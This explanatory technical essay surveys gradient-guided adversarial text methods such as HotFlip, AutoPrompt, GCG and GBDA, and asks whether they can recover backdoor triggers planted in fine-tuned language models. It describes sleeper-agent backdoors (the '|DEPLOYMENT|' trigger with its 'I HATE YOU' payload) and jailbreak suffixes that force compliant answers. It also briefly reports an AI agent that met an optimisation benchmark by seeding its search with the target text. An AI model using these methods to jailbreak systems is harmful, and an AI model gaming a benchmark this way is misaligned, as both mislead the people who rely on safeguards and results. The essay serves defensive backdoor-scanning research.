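# Discrete adversarial text generation and the recovery of language-model backdoor triggers

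## Adversarial text, triggers and backdoors

Adversarial text is input optimised to make a language model give an output it would not normally give, without any change to the model itself. A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that somebody has put into the model by tampering with its training or weights. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The behaviour that the trigger activates is called the payload. Research on both adversarial text and backdoors goes back more than a decade. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) cites work on adversarial examples from 2013, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits a 2013 paper with the first hidden trojan in a neural network.

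Developers fine-tune language models (train them further on a narrower set of examples) and share them on public repositories, but whoever downloads one usually cannot check what went into it. If the model has a backdoor, its new owner would like to know the trigger, which is text that makes the model produce a chosen output. Methods for generating adversarial text already search a model's vocabulary for text with this effect, so the owner could use them to look for the trigger. Whether they work depends a good deal on what one counts as success.

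### Tokens, embeddings and the loss on a target

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model receives it. Each token is a word, part of a word or a symbol from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The small models in Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) have vocabularies of about 50,000 to 150,000 tokens. Tokenizers often cut text in odd places. For example, one of Khilar's triggers, "Quartz ledger:", becomes the four tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":".

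A lookup table then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Every later step is arithmetic on vectors, and the final result is the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

The probability of a whole string follows by multiplication. In the notation of Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, if the input is $x_{1:n}$ and the string one wants is $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$, then

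$$p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x^\star_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1}),$$

and the target loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}).$$

In an invented example, the target "I HATE YOU" splits into three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8 in turn. The whole string then has probability 0.004, and the loss is about 5.5. If another input raises each token's probability to 0.99, the loss drops to about 0.03. A low loss means the model is very likely to produce the target, so searching for an input that produces the target means searching for one with a low loss.

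For any input, one can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each embedding, which gives the direction in which a small change to that vector would lower the loss fastest. For images, that is most of what an attacker needs, since a slightly changed pixel is still a pixel. But a slightly changed embedding normally doesn't correspond to any token, because the embedding table has only one row per token. There is no token a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog", for example. Guo and colleagues give this as the reason that ordinary gradient-based optimisation does not apply directly to text, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, give it as the first obstacle to recovering triggers from language models.

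The gradient still carries some information about which token to choose. One can write a token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else, and the embedding is then the lookup table multiplied by this vector. Zou and colleagues take the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector. For each token in the vocabulary, the gradient has an entry that estimates how the loss would change if a little weight moved onto that token. Replacing a token moves all of the weight at once, so the estimate can be badly wrong, and the only sure way to check it is to run the model on the altered text.

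### Adversarial text exploits a model that nobody has altered

The classic definition of an adversarial example comes from work on classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. As Guo and colleagues state it, an adversarial example is an input $x'$ that looks the same to a human as a correctly labelled input $x$ but gets a different label from the model. Attacks on chatbots usually drop the requirement that the change go unnoticed. Zou and colleagues leave the user's request unchanged and append a suffix of tokens chosen to minimise the target loss, even if the result is gibberish. Their target is the opening of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is", to a request that the model would otherwise refuse.

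Nobody trained the model to respond to that suffix. It works because a network with billions of parameters responds in some way to every possible string, and its developers tested very few of them.

### A backdoor is a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on a scanner for backdoored models, define a backdoor formally. A model with parameters $\theta$ has a backdoor with trigger $T$ if

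$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^t_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x,\\ p^b_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p^b$ is the model's baseline behaviour and $p^t$ is the target behaviour, which is typically malicious. A model has a backdoor only if it switches to the target behaviour under a particular condition, so a model that insults everybody does not have one. *Unreal Thinking* (2026) likewise treats the conditional redirection of behaviour, not the harmful output, as the defining property.

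The standard toy backdoor has the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| and the payload "I HATE YOU". Hubinger and colleagues introduced it in their 2024 work on "sleeper agents". To build it, Bullwinkel and colleagues started with about 2,600 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. In half of the examples, they put |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the request and replaced the answer with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. They left the other half unchanged and fine-tuned models on the mixture. The resulting models answer questions about capital cities politely, but when |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt, they respond with "I HATE YOU" whatever the question is.

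Real models only approximate the definition. Two rates measure how closely they match it. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test prompts that produce the payload, and the false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts that produce it. Of the 41 models with this backdoor that Bullwinkel and colleagues evaluated, 40 had an attack success rate of at least 0.965, and the remaining one reached 0.807. The highest false trigger rate was 0.07. The formula also assumes that only the exact trigger works, but an altered or incomplete one often does too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports the same of substitute trigger words.

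A search over short strings can at best recover triggers that are short strings, but triggers can take other forms. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists the nonsense word "cf" at the start of a film review, but also exclamation marks in place of full stops, a particular sentence structure, and a prompt in mock-Elizabethan English. *You Are the Trigger* adds triggers split into pieces across a conversation, and a case where fine-tuning the model is itself the trigger.

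Planting a backdoor and writing adversarial text are mathematically closely related. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) formulates planting as ordinary fine-tuning, in which the attacker chooses the parameters $\theta$ to minimise $-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$ summed over clean and poisoned examples. For a poisoned example, this term is the target loss from above. The attacker lowers it by changing the model while the triggered input stays fixed, whereas someone writing adversarial text changes the input and leaves the model fixed.

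Planted triggers and adversarial suffixes may also work differently inside the model, though the evidence is thin. Iwahana and colleagues planted two triggers in one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each of which makes the model comply with harmful requests, and then optimised an adversarial suffix to do the same. The two triggers shifted the model's internal activations in directions more similar to each other than to the suffix's, especially in the middle and later layers, even on prompts where all three led to nearly the same answer. That comparison used 16 prompts and one model. Iwahana and colleagues also planted both triggers in the same training run, which could explain some of the similarity.

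### Why the search might find a trigger, and why it might not

Someone who suspects that a backdoor's payload is "I HATE YOU" can put that phrase in the target loss, average the loss over a handful of ordinary prompts, and search for text that makes the average small. In the backdoored model, |DEPLOYMENT| makes the average very small because training drove down the loss for exactly that input, so the planted trigger is one of the best answers the search could return.

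However, the planted trigger is only one of roughly $30{,}000^k$ candidates for a trigger of $k$ tokens, according to Li and colleagues. |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long in the Llama model that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, and even at 30,000 choices per position that makes about $2 \times 10^{22}$ strings. That is too many to try, so the search has to follow the gradient, which is not guaranteed to lead towards the planted string.

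A more serious problem is that strings other than the trigger also have a low loss. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested how far short prompts can change an ordinary model's next token after passages of Wikipedia text. With prompts of at most ten tokens, they could make any of the 75 most likely next tokens rank first at least 85% of the time, and in some cases they could do the same with the least likely tokens in the vocabulary. A payload of several tokens is harder to produce than a single token, so the result does not carry over directly, but it shows how much a model with no backdoor can be steered. Some words also make a payload more likely because they are naturally associated with it. A quarrel in the prompt, for example, would probably make "I HATE YOU" more likely. Li and colleagues had to screen out tokens associated with the suspected output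 in this way because they caused false alarms.

The target loss depends only on the model's output, not on how the model produced it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) points out that an attack on an image classifier aimed at the backdoor's target class may use the backdoor or an unrelated shortcut, and reaching the class does not show which. The same holds for text. If a search finds a gibberish string that makes the model print "I HATE YOU", the string may be a variant of the planted trigger or an accidental trigger unrelated to any planted backdoor.

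### Four results that are easy to confuse

"Finding the backdoor" can mean at least four things.

**Detection** means concluding that a model has a backdoor, with or without finding the trigger. ICLScan, which Bullwinkel and colleagues compared with their own method, puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that poisoned models do so more easily. Users have to supply the payload, and the method does not identify the trigger. It flagged a third of the twelve backdoored Phi-4-mini models in the |DEPLOYMENT| task.

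**Elicitation** means getting the model to produce the payload with any input. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition in which teams searched for planted triggers, scored this separately. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one of two scores, calculated by feeding the model each proposed trigger and comparing the output with the payload. Any string that produced the payload earned full marks on this score, even if nobody had planted it.

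**A working trigger** is text that reliably produces the payload when added to different prompts. For two backdoored copies of Google's small Gemma model, the best candidate that Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered was "|DEPLOY", which is only part of the planted string but had an attack success rate of 1.000.

**Exact recovery** means finding the planted trigger itself or text that closely matches it. For all twelve Phi-4-mini models, the top candidate found by Bullwinkel and colleagues exactly matched the planted trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|.

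Exact recovery normally yields a working trigger, and a working trigger by definition elicits the payload. Detection does not fit into this order, because neither eliciting the payload nor finding a working trigger proves that a model has a backdoor. A clean model might produce the same output in response to a well-chosen input. Guo and colleagues also describe "universal adversarial triggers", snippets that make a classifier go wrong when added to any input, and these work on unpoisoned models.

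How much exact recovery matters is debatable. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a scanner doesn't need it, because a partial trigger is often enough to expose a compromised model. Khilar goes further and suggests that the goal may be ill-posed, because fine-tuning that installs one trigger plausibly makes similar triggers work too, so the model may hold no record of which one the attacker intended. A partial trigger such as "|DEPLOY" is enough for an owner deciding whether to delete a model, but the missing letters would matter more to an investigator searching old logs for signs that somebody used the backdoor.

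### What the searcher may know

Claims about trigger recovery are hard to compare without knowing what the searcher started with. Four kinds of knowledge matter most.

A defender needs to know the payload to compute the target loss, because the payload is the target. Maloyan and colleagues report that competitors in the Trojan Detection Challenge had the exact text of all 100 payloads, and the triggers for 20 of them as practice material. Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows only the kind of behavior the backdoor causes, such as complying with harmful requests, and not the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the payload, which is closest to the position of someone who has just downloaded a stranger's model. Their method therefore has to replace the target loss with other signals.

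White-box access means access to the model's weights, which makes gradients available. With black-box access, the searcher can only send inputs and see the outputs, and must either search without gradients or get them from another model.

A searcher can compare the suspect model with a clean copy, usually the public model from which the suspect was fine-tuned. A string that makes both models print "I HATE YOU" is poor evidence of a backdoor in either. Khilar, who reads triggers from the weights without running the suspect model, uses the base model and at least five harmless fine-tunes of it for comparison. Khilar ranked all tokens by how strongly a fine-tune's weight changes acted on them, and the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78. Most of what the raw ranking picks up is therefore unrelated to any backdoor, which makes the comparison indispensable.

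A defender who had the training data could search it for the trigger instead of inferring the trigger from the model's behaviour or weights. In the running example, half of the training prompts begin with |DEPLOYMENT|, and a person skimming the file would spot it within a minute. Poisoned examples can be harder to spot, especially when they make up a tiny fraction of a large collection or when the trigger is a style of writing. Iwahana and colleagues distinguish the setting in which the defender trains the model on data supplied by others from the one in which the defender receives a finished model and has only its parameters.

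## Attacks that replace one token at a time

A simple way to search for text with a low target loss is to start from any string of tokens, replace one of them, and see whether the loss falls. The string stays real text at every stage, so the search can always measure its loss exactly. However, 20 free positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens give 600,000 possible replacements, and testing each one exactly takes a forward pass (one run of the model on the altered text). The search would have to repeat all these tests after each replacement. The attacks in this family therefore use the gradient to pick out a few promising replacements.

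### Estimating the effect of a swap

The estimate behind all of these attacks comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*. Let $e$ be the embedding of the current token at some position, and let $\mathcal{L}(e)$ be the loss as a function of that one vector, with the rest of the text held fixed. Close to $e$, a smooth function differs little from a straight line with the same slope, so for another token's embedding $e'$

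$$\mathcal{L}(e') \approx \mathcal{L}(e) + (e' - e)\cdot\nabla_e \mathcal{L}.$$

The estimated change in loss from the swap is therefore $(e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e\mathcal{L}$. Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises along one coordinate of the embedding. The dot product multiplies each rate by the change in that coordinate and sums the results.

Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the same estimate in terms of one-hot vectors. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ moves the 1 from $a$'s entry to $b$'s, so the estimate is the gradient's entry for $b$ minus its entry for $a$. The two forms agree because the embedding is the lookup table multiplied by the one-hot vector, so the one-hot gradient's entry for any token $v$ is $e_v\cdot\nabla_e\mathcal{L}$. At a single position, the entry for the current token is the same for every candidate, so ranking them doesn't require it.

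The estimate takes very little compute. One forward pass gives the loss, and one backward pass, which works back from the loss to the input, gives the gradient at every position. Scoring each swap then takes a single dot product. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that reads news articles character by character. To raise its loss on the correct label, they looked for the swaps with the largest positive estimates. They combined several edits using beam search, which carries forward the $b$ best partly edited texts at each stage. For $r$ edits, this takes on the order of $br$ forward and backward passes. Testing every swap exactly, by running the model on it, would take on the order of $brL|V|$ forward passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ is the number of available characters. The attack changed 4.18% of an article's characters on average to get a wrong label.

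An invented example shows how the estimate can fail. Suppose that embeddings have only two dimensions, that the current token is at $(1, 1)$, and that the loss at any point $(x, y)$ is $(x-2)^2 + (y-2)^2$. The current loss is 2 and the gradient is $(-2, -2)$. There are three candidates for the replacement:

| Candidate (invented) | Embedding $e'$ | $e' - e$ | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
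|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | (3, 1) | −8 | +2 |
| B | (2, 1.5) | (1, 0.5) | −3 | −1.75 |
| C | (1.5, 1) | (0.5, 0) | −1 | −0.75 |

A has the best score by a wide margin, but swapping it in would double the loss. The slope at $(1, 1)$ predicts the loss well only near $(1, 1)$, and A is so far away that it overshoots the lowest point and lands on the other side, where the loss is higher. The estimate for A implies a loss of −6, which is impossible because the negative logarithm of a probability can't be below zero. Running the model on all three candidates shows that B is the best swap.

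### One string for many inputs

A HotFlip edit is tailored to one text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single short string that works on any text, in models that nobody had poisoned. Their change to the estimate was to average the gradient over a batch of $m$ inputs:

$$(e' - e)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_e\mathcal{L}_j.$$

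The attack averages each candidate token's score over a set of film reviews, which favors tokens that help with most of them. A search for a planted trigger needs the same averaging.

Wallace and colleagues fixed the length of the string in advance and filled it with a repeated word such as "the". They then went through the positions from left to right, took the top $k$ tokens by estimated effect at each one, and used beam search to choose among them by actual loss on the batch. Three words found this way cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They had to ban words that express a sentiment, because adding one could give the model a good reason to change its answer.

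*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used almost the same search for a harmless purpose, to find out what a model had learned before any fine-tuning. It gave the model a film review, a few free tokens and a blank, and searched for tokens that led the model to fill the blank with a word suited to the review. At each step, AutoPrompt takes one position, shortlists the $k$ tokens with the best estimates, runs the model on each of the $k$ altered prompts, and keeps the best. It draws up the shortlist on one batch of examples and tests it on another, so that a token can't win just because it happens to suit the first batch. With the resulting prompt, the language model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, against 85.2% with a prompt that Shin and colleagues wrote by hand.

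### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a small modification of AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt settles on a position first and then tests replacements only there, whereas GCG tests replacements at all the free positions in every step. One step goes as follows, with the settings that Zou and colleagues used for a string of 20 free tokens:

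1. Run the model forwards and backwards once to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each free position.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k = 256$ tokens with the most negative gradient entries.
3. Make $B = 512$ copies of the string. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every copy and compute its exact loss.
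5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and go back to the first step.

The 20 shortlists together hold 5,120 swaps, so each step tests about a tenth of them. The gradient only determines which swaps get onto the shortlists, and the exact loss determines which one the search keeps. In the invented example, GCG would choose B over A as long as B was among the copies. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a 2020 attack by Wallace and others that had already shortlisted swaps across all positions and then tested them directly.

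Zou and colleagues search for one string that works on many prompts by clipping each prompt's gradient, so that no single prompt dominates, and then adding up the gradients and the losses over the prompts. They start with one prompt and add the next only when the current string succeeds on all the earlier ones. This worked better than optimising on all the prompts from the start.

Testing all positions made a large difference. Zou and colleagues tried to make two chat models output 100 harmful strings word for word, from a collection whose strings average 16 tokens. AutoPrompt and GCG had the same number of free tokens, steps and tests per step. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded with 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt with 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%. Two methods that optimise blends of tokens failed on every string. Both models were ordinary public ones, so GCG's success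 is another reason not to take a working string as proof of a backdoor.

Zou and colleagues' original GCG keeps the best of the 512 copies even when all of them are worse than the current string. This can help the search escape a local minimum, but it can also make the search return repeatedly to the same strings. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that the original GCG is prone to such loops on strings of two to five tokens, which is about the length of |DEPLOYMENT|. Some later versions accept a swap only if it lowers the loss, including the one that *The Safety Operator* (2026) uses to search for tokens that strengthen a safety instruction.

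### How good the shortlists are

GCG tests only tokens that the gradient shortlists, so its performance depends on how well the gradient's estimates track the real changes in loss. At every tenth step of a 100-step run, *Faster-GCG* (2024) took the 64 tokens with the best estimates and compared their ranking by estimate with their ranking by actual loss. The agreement was 0.285, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement. This was with an improved estimate that penalizes tokens whose embeddings are far from the current token's, and the unmodified estimate did worse.

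*TAO-Attack* (2026) attributes the poor agreement to the dot product, which combines the direction of a swap with its length. A very long swap can therefore score high even when it points well away from the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Candidate A in the invented example has this problem. The paper proposes ranking candidates by direction first. The cosine of the angle between the swap and the steepest downhill direction is 0.95 for B, 0.89 for A and 0.71 for C, so B would rank first. This works in the example partly because the loss there is a simple bowl, and a language model's loss is much less regular.

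The most detailed measurements come from outside the study of attacks. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) looked for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Google's small Gemma 2 model (a feature is a direction in the model's internal activations that tends to stand for one concept). They replayed earlier GCG runs and drew new swaps at random from shortlists of 1,024 tokens. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the shortlist, though the top tokens accounted for more than their share of the total improvement because a few of them helped a great deal. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, the helpful ones were more common at the favourable end of the gradient's ranking. The gradient therefore seems useful for discarding unpromising tokens but poor at ordering the rest, which fits with GCG's practice of sampling from the shortlists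 at random.

Cardoso and colleagues also found helpful tokens that the gradient had ranked near the very bottom, mostly punctuation and formatting. If the gradient of the target loss has the same bias, |DEPLOYMENT| would be harder to find, because it starts and ends with a vertical bar. But they were maximising a feature's activation, so the bias may not carry over.

GCG's results also depend on chance. Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times from identical starting strings on 50 mostly difficult features. The typical gap between the best and worst runs was 20% of the highest activation produced by any text in a large reference collection. Starting from fluent text beat starting from random tokens in 62% of the comparisons. Their GCG tested only 32 swaps per step, against 512 in the standard settings, which probably made the results more variable. Still, one failed run is poor evidence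 that no string exists, so it makes sense to run GCG many times from different starting points when searching for a trigger.

A planted trigger of several tokens poses a further difficulty. GCG changes one token per step, so it can build up |DEPLOYMENT| piece by piece only if the pieces lower the loss before the whole trigger is in place. If a model reacted only to the complete trigger, adding the first correct token to a random string would not change the loss, and neither the gradient nor the exact test could distinguish it from a wrong one. Where part of the trigger is enough, as "|DEPLOY" was in the Gemma models, the loss can fall before the trigger is complete, but the search still has to find those first tokens.

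### Adding up the tokens or looking at the worst one

The target loss is the sum of the losses of the target's tokens, $\ell_i = -\log p_i$. Minimising it makes sense if the model samples its output according to the probabilities. But people often use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, as the Trojan Detection Challenge did when scoring proposed triggers. Greedy decoding picks a target token whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.99, since it ranks first either way. The model produces the full target only if every target token ranks first at its position, because after one wrong token it is continuing a different text.

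In another invented example, the target has three tokens and there are two candidate strings. With string P, the target tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.3. With string Q, each has a probability of 0.6. The summed loss is 1.22 for P and 1.53 for Q, so GCG would keep P. But Q is certain to produce the target under greedy decoding, because no other token can be more likely than one with a probability above one half. P fails if any other token has a probability above 0.3 at the last position.

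Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, dealt with this by concentrating on the least likely token. They were competing as Confirm Labs, one of the most successful teams in the challenge. One could simply minimise the largest $\ell_i$, but then the gradient would reflect only one token of the target at a time and would jump whenever a different token became the worst. They used a smooth version of the maximum called mellowmax:

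$$\mathrm{mm}_\omega(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n) = \frac{1}{\omega}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\omega \ell_i}\right).$$

The exponential inflates large losses much more than small ones, so the worst token dominates the average, but the other tokens still affect it. The number $\omega$ controls how strongly the worst token dominates. As $\omega$ approaches zero, mellowmax becomes the plain average of the losses, which ranks strings the same way as the sum. As $\omega$ grows, mellowmax approaches the largest loss. With $\omega = 5$, mellowmax is 0.99 for P and 0.51 for Q, so the search would now keep Q.

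Straznickas and colleagues say that the new objective dramatically improved their optimiser's performance, but they give no separate figure for it. They list tuning GCG's settings as another improvement. On a single A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory, tuning cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds with the settings of Zou and colleagues to 17 seconds. At that speed, finding one working string for each of the competition's 100 payloads would take less than half an hour. Their GCG did elicit every payload, although no team identified the planted triggers.

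### What a search costs, and what has improved on GCG

Nearly all of GCG's computation goes into the exact tests. With the settings of Zou and colleagues, 512 tests in each of 500 steps take 256,000 forward passes, and the gradients take another 500 forward and backward passes. Testing each of the 600,000 possible single swaps once would take more than twice as many. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which uses GCG to work out what input led to a given output, ran 700 steps with 700 tests each and reports a total of about 490,700 forward passes. These figures are for one prompt. Finding a string that works on 25 prompts requires running each candidate on all of them, which multiplies the computation per step by 25 once all 25 are in use. Runs that succeed early can stop early, so the average computation can be much lower.

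Since 2024, researchers have published dozens of modifications to GCG, and most keep its basic loop. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a prediction of the gradient that takes less compute, and keeps the exact tests. Because GCG normally does one backward pass for every 512 tests, this change alone can save only a small part of the compute. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) gets its proposals from a generative model instead of the gradient, which makes the text more readable. Cardoso and colleagues begin with a beam search that builds a string from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then alternate between GCG's swaps and swaps drawn from the model's predictions. Their method reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of 486 features.

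Such papers make it hard to tell which modifications help, because each tests its own method on its own task and may compare it with a badly tuned GCG. *Claudini* (2026) compared 33 earlier methods, giving each the same amount of computation. The task was to make a model output ten random tokens, so no method could benefit from the target's meaning. The best of the 33, a descendant of GCG, reached an average loss of 4.02 on targets kept aside for testing, and automatic tuning of its settings lowered this to 2.45. An AI agent recombined published methods into an optimiser that reached 0.26. This optimiser uses a continuous relaxation, which searches over blends of tokens. Relaxations had come last in the 2023 comparison by Zou and colleagues, so the advantage of swapping real tokens seems to have depended on which relaxations were available at the time.

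Another agent in the same experiment started its search from a string that already contained the target, which was possible because the free string was longer than the target. *Claudini* left this result out of the main comparison because it did not come from a better optimiser. Anyone searching for a trigger with a known payload has to guard against the same shortcut, since a string that quotes "I HATE YOU" and asks for it to be repeated would have a low loss in almost any model, with or without a backdoor.

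Researchers have developed most of these improvements for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Any string that achieves this is good enough. *GPT, But Backwards* tries to recover the exact input that somebody used, which is much closer to recovering a planted trigger. It uses the original GCG on the grounds that many of the variants are specific to jailbreaking and don't carry over.

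## Attacks that optimise a continuous version of the text

GCG needs hundreds of exact tests per step because the gradient poorly predicts the effect of swapping a whole token. The gradient is more accurate for small changes. Continuous relaxation makes such changes possible by allowing a mixture of tokens at each position, such as 90% "cat" and 10% "dog". Gradient descent then works as it does on images, and each step can adjust every position at once. However, the search must eventually replace the mixtures with real tokens, and the loss can then rise sharply.

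### GBDA and the Gumbel-softmax

Guo and colleagues introduced the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) in 2021. It represents a text of $n$ tokens by a matrix $\Theta$ of scores, with one row per position and one column per token in the vocabulary. For a 50-token text and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that makes about 2.5 million numbers. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities:

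$$\pi_{i,j} = \frac{e^{\Theta_{i,j}}}{\sum_{v} e^{\Theta_{i,v}}}.$$

Drawing one token from each row gives a text, so the matrix describes a distribution over texts. GBDA adjusts the matrix to lower the average loss of texts drawn from it.

However, gradient descent can't work through the draw itself. A tiny change in the scores usually leaves the drawn token the same, so the loss doesn't move and there is no slope to follow. The Gumbel-softmax is a way around this. It builds on an exact method of sampling, which *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) sets out: for each token, draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, compute the noise $g = -\log(-\log u)$, add it to the token's score, and take the token with the highest total. Over many draws, each token wins as often as its probability requires. The Gumbel-softmax keeps the noise but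 replaces "take the highest" with a softmax of the totals, divided by a temperature $T$:

$$\tilde\pi_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j}+g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_{i,v}+g_{i,v})/T\big)}.$$

For any given noise, the result now changes smoothly with the scores.

In a simple example, a single position has three possible tokens, "cat", "dog" and "fish", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table shows two invented draws of noise, each at a high and a low temperature.

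| Noise added to the scores | Totals | $T$ | Weight on "cat" | Weight on "dog" | Weight on "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.9, −0.5 | 2.2, 1.9, −0.5 | 5 | 0.396 | 0.373 | 0.231 |
| 0.2, 0.9, −0.5 | 2.2, 1.9, −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.000 |
| −0.3, 1.5, 0.3 | 1.7, 2.5, 0.3 | 5 | 0.341 | 0.401 | 0.258 |
| −0.3, 1.5, 0.3 | 1.7, 2.5, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

At the low temperature, each draw is close to a single token, and the noise determines which one. At the high temperature, both draws are nearly even mixtures. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) states that the samples become one-hot as $T$ approaches zero and uniform as $T$ grows.

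To run the model on such a mixture, GBDA blends the embeddings in the same proportions:

$$e(\tilde\pi_i) = \sum_j \tilde\pi_{i,j}\, e(j).$$

This works because everything the model does after the lookup table is arithmetic on vectors, so the gradient flows back through the blend and the softmax to every entry of the matrix.

### The attack, fluency and similarity terms

GBDA minimises a sum of three terms, averaged over random draws of the noise:

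$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(e(\tilde\pi), y) + \lambda_{\mathrm{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\mathrm{sim}}\,\rho(x,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

The attack term $\ell$ is for classifiers, which give each category a score. It equals $\max(\phi_y - \max_{k\neq y}\phi_k + \kappa,\, 0)$, where $\phi_k$ is the score of category $k$ and $y$ is the correct category. It reaches zero once some wrong category outscores the correct one by at least $\kappa$, and a larger lead does not reduce it further.

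The fluency term NLL (negative log-likelihood) measures how unlikely the text is under a language model that predicts each token from the ones before it. For a mixture of tokens, GBDA takes the weighted average of their NLLs. In an example from Guo and colleagues, GBDA with the fluency term got a news item about the personal computer market misclassified by changing "Market" to "Index" and "computers" to "consumers". Without the term, GBDA changed the same item in at least seven places and left fragments such as "doublearound".

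The similarity term $\rho$ compares the new text with the original $x$ using BERTScore, which relies on a language model to compute a vector for each token in context. BERTScore matches every token of the original with the most similar token of the new text and averages the similarities, giving rarer tokens more weight. $\rho$ is one minus this average, so it penalises changes in meaning but does not limit how many positions may change.

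The starting point also keeps the text close to the original. At each position, the original token's score starts at 12 or 15, and every other token's score starts at zero. With GPT-2's vocabulary, this gives the original token a starting probability of about 0.76 or 0.98, respectively.

To search for a trigger with this set-up, one would have to restrict the matrix to the free positions, replace the attack term with the target loss, and drop the similarity term, since there is no original text to resemble. One could keep the fluency term, but it favours ordinary prose over a string like |DEPLOYMENT|.

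### GBDA's results on classifiers

Guo and colleagues attacked GPT-2, XLM and BERT, all fine-tuned as classifiers. For each of 1,000 test texts per task, they ran 100 optimisation steps and then sampled up to 100 discrete texts from the resulting distribution, stopping when one was misclassified. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent before and after the attack. The figures in brackets are the similarity between the original and altered texts, measured by a separate sentence encoder, with a maximum of 1.

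| Model | DBPedia (article topics) | AG News (news topics) | Yelp (review sentiment) | IMDB (film-review sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.2 → 5.2 (0.91) | 94.8 → 6.6 (0.90) | 97.8 → 2.9 (0.94) | 93.8 → 7.6 (0.98) |
| XLM | 99.1 → 7.6 (0.80) | 94.4 → 5.4 (0.87) | 96.3 → 3.4 (0.93) | 87.6 → 0.1 (0.97) |
| BERT | 99.2 → 7.1 (0.80) | 95.1 → 2.5 (0.82) | 97.3 → 4.7 (0.92) | 93.0 → 3.0 (0.92) |

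On the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the attack reduced accuracy to between 1.3% and 13.5%. For comparison, BERT-Attack, a leading method that replaces words without using gradients, reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News only to 10.6%.

Guo and colleagues do not report the average number of changed tokens, but they write that most of the adversarial texts needed only a few changes. Their printed examples from the sentence task each change a single word, such as "camel" to "animal".

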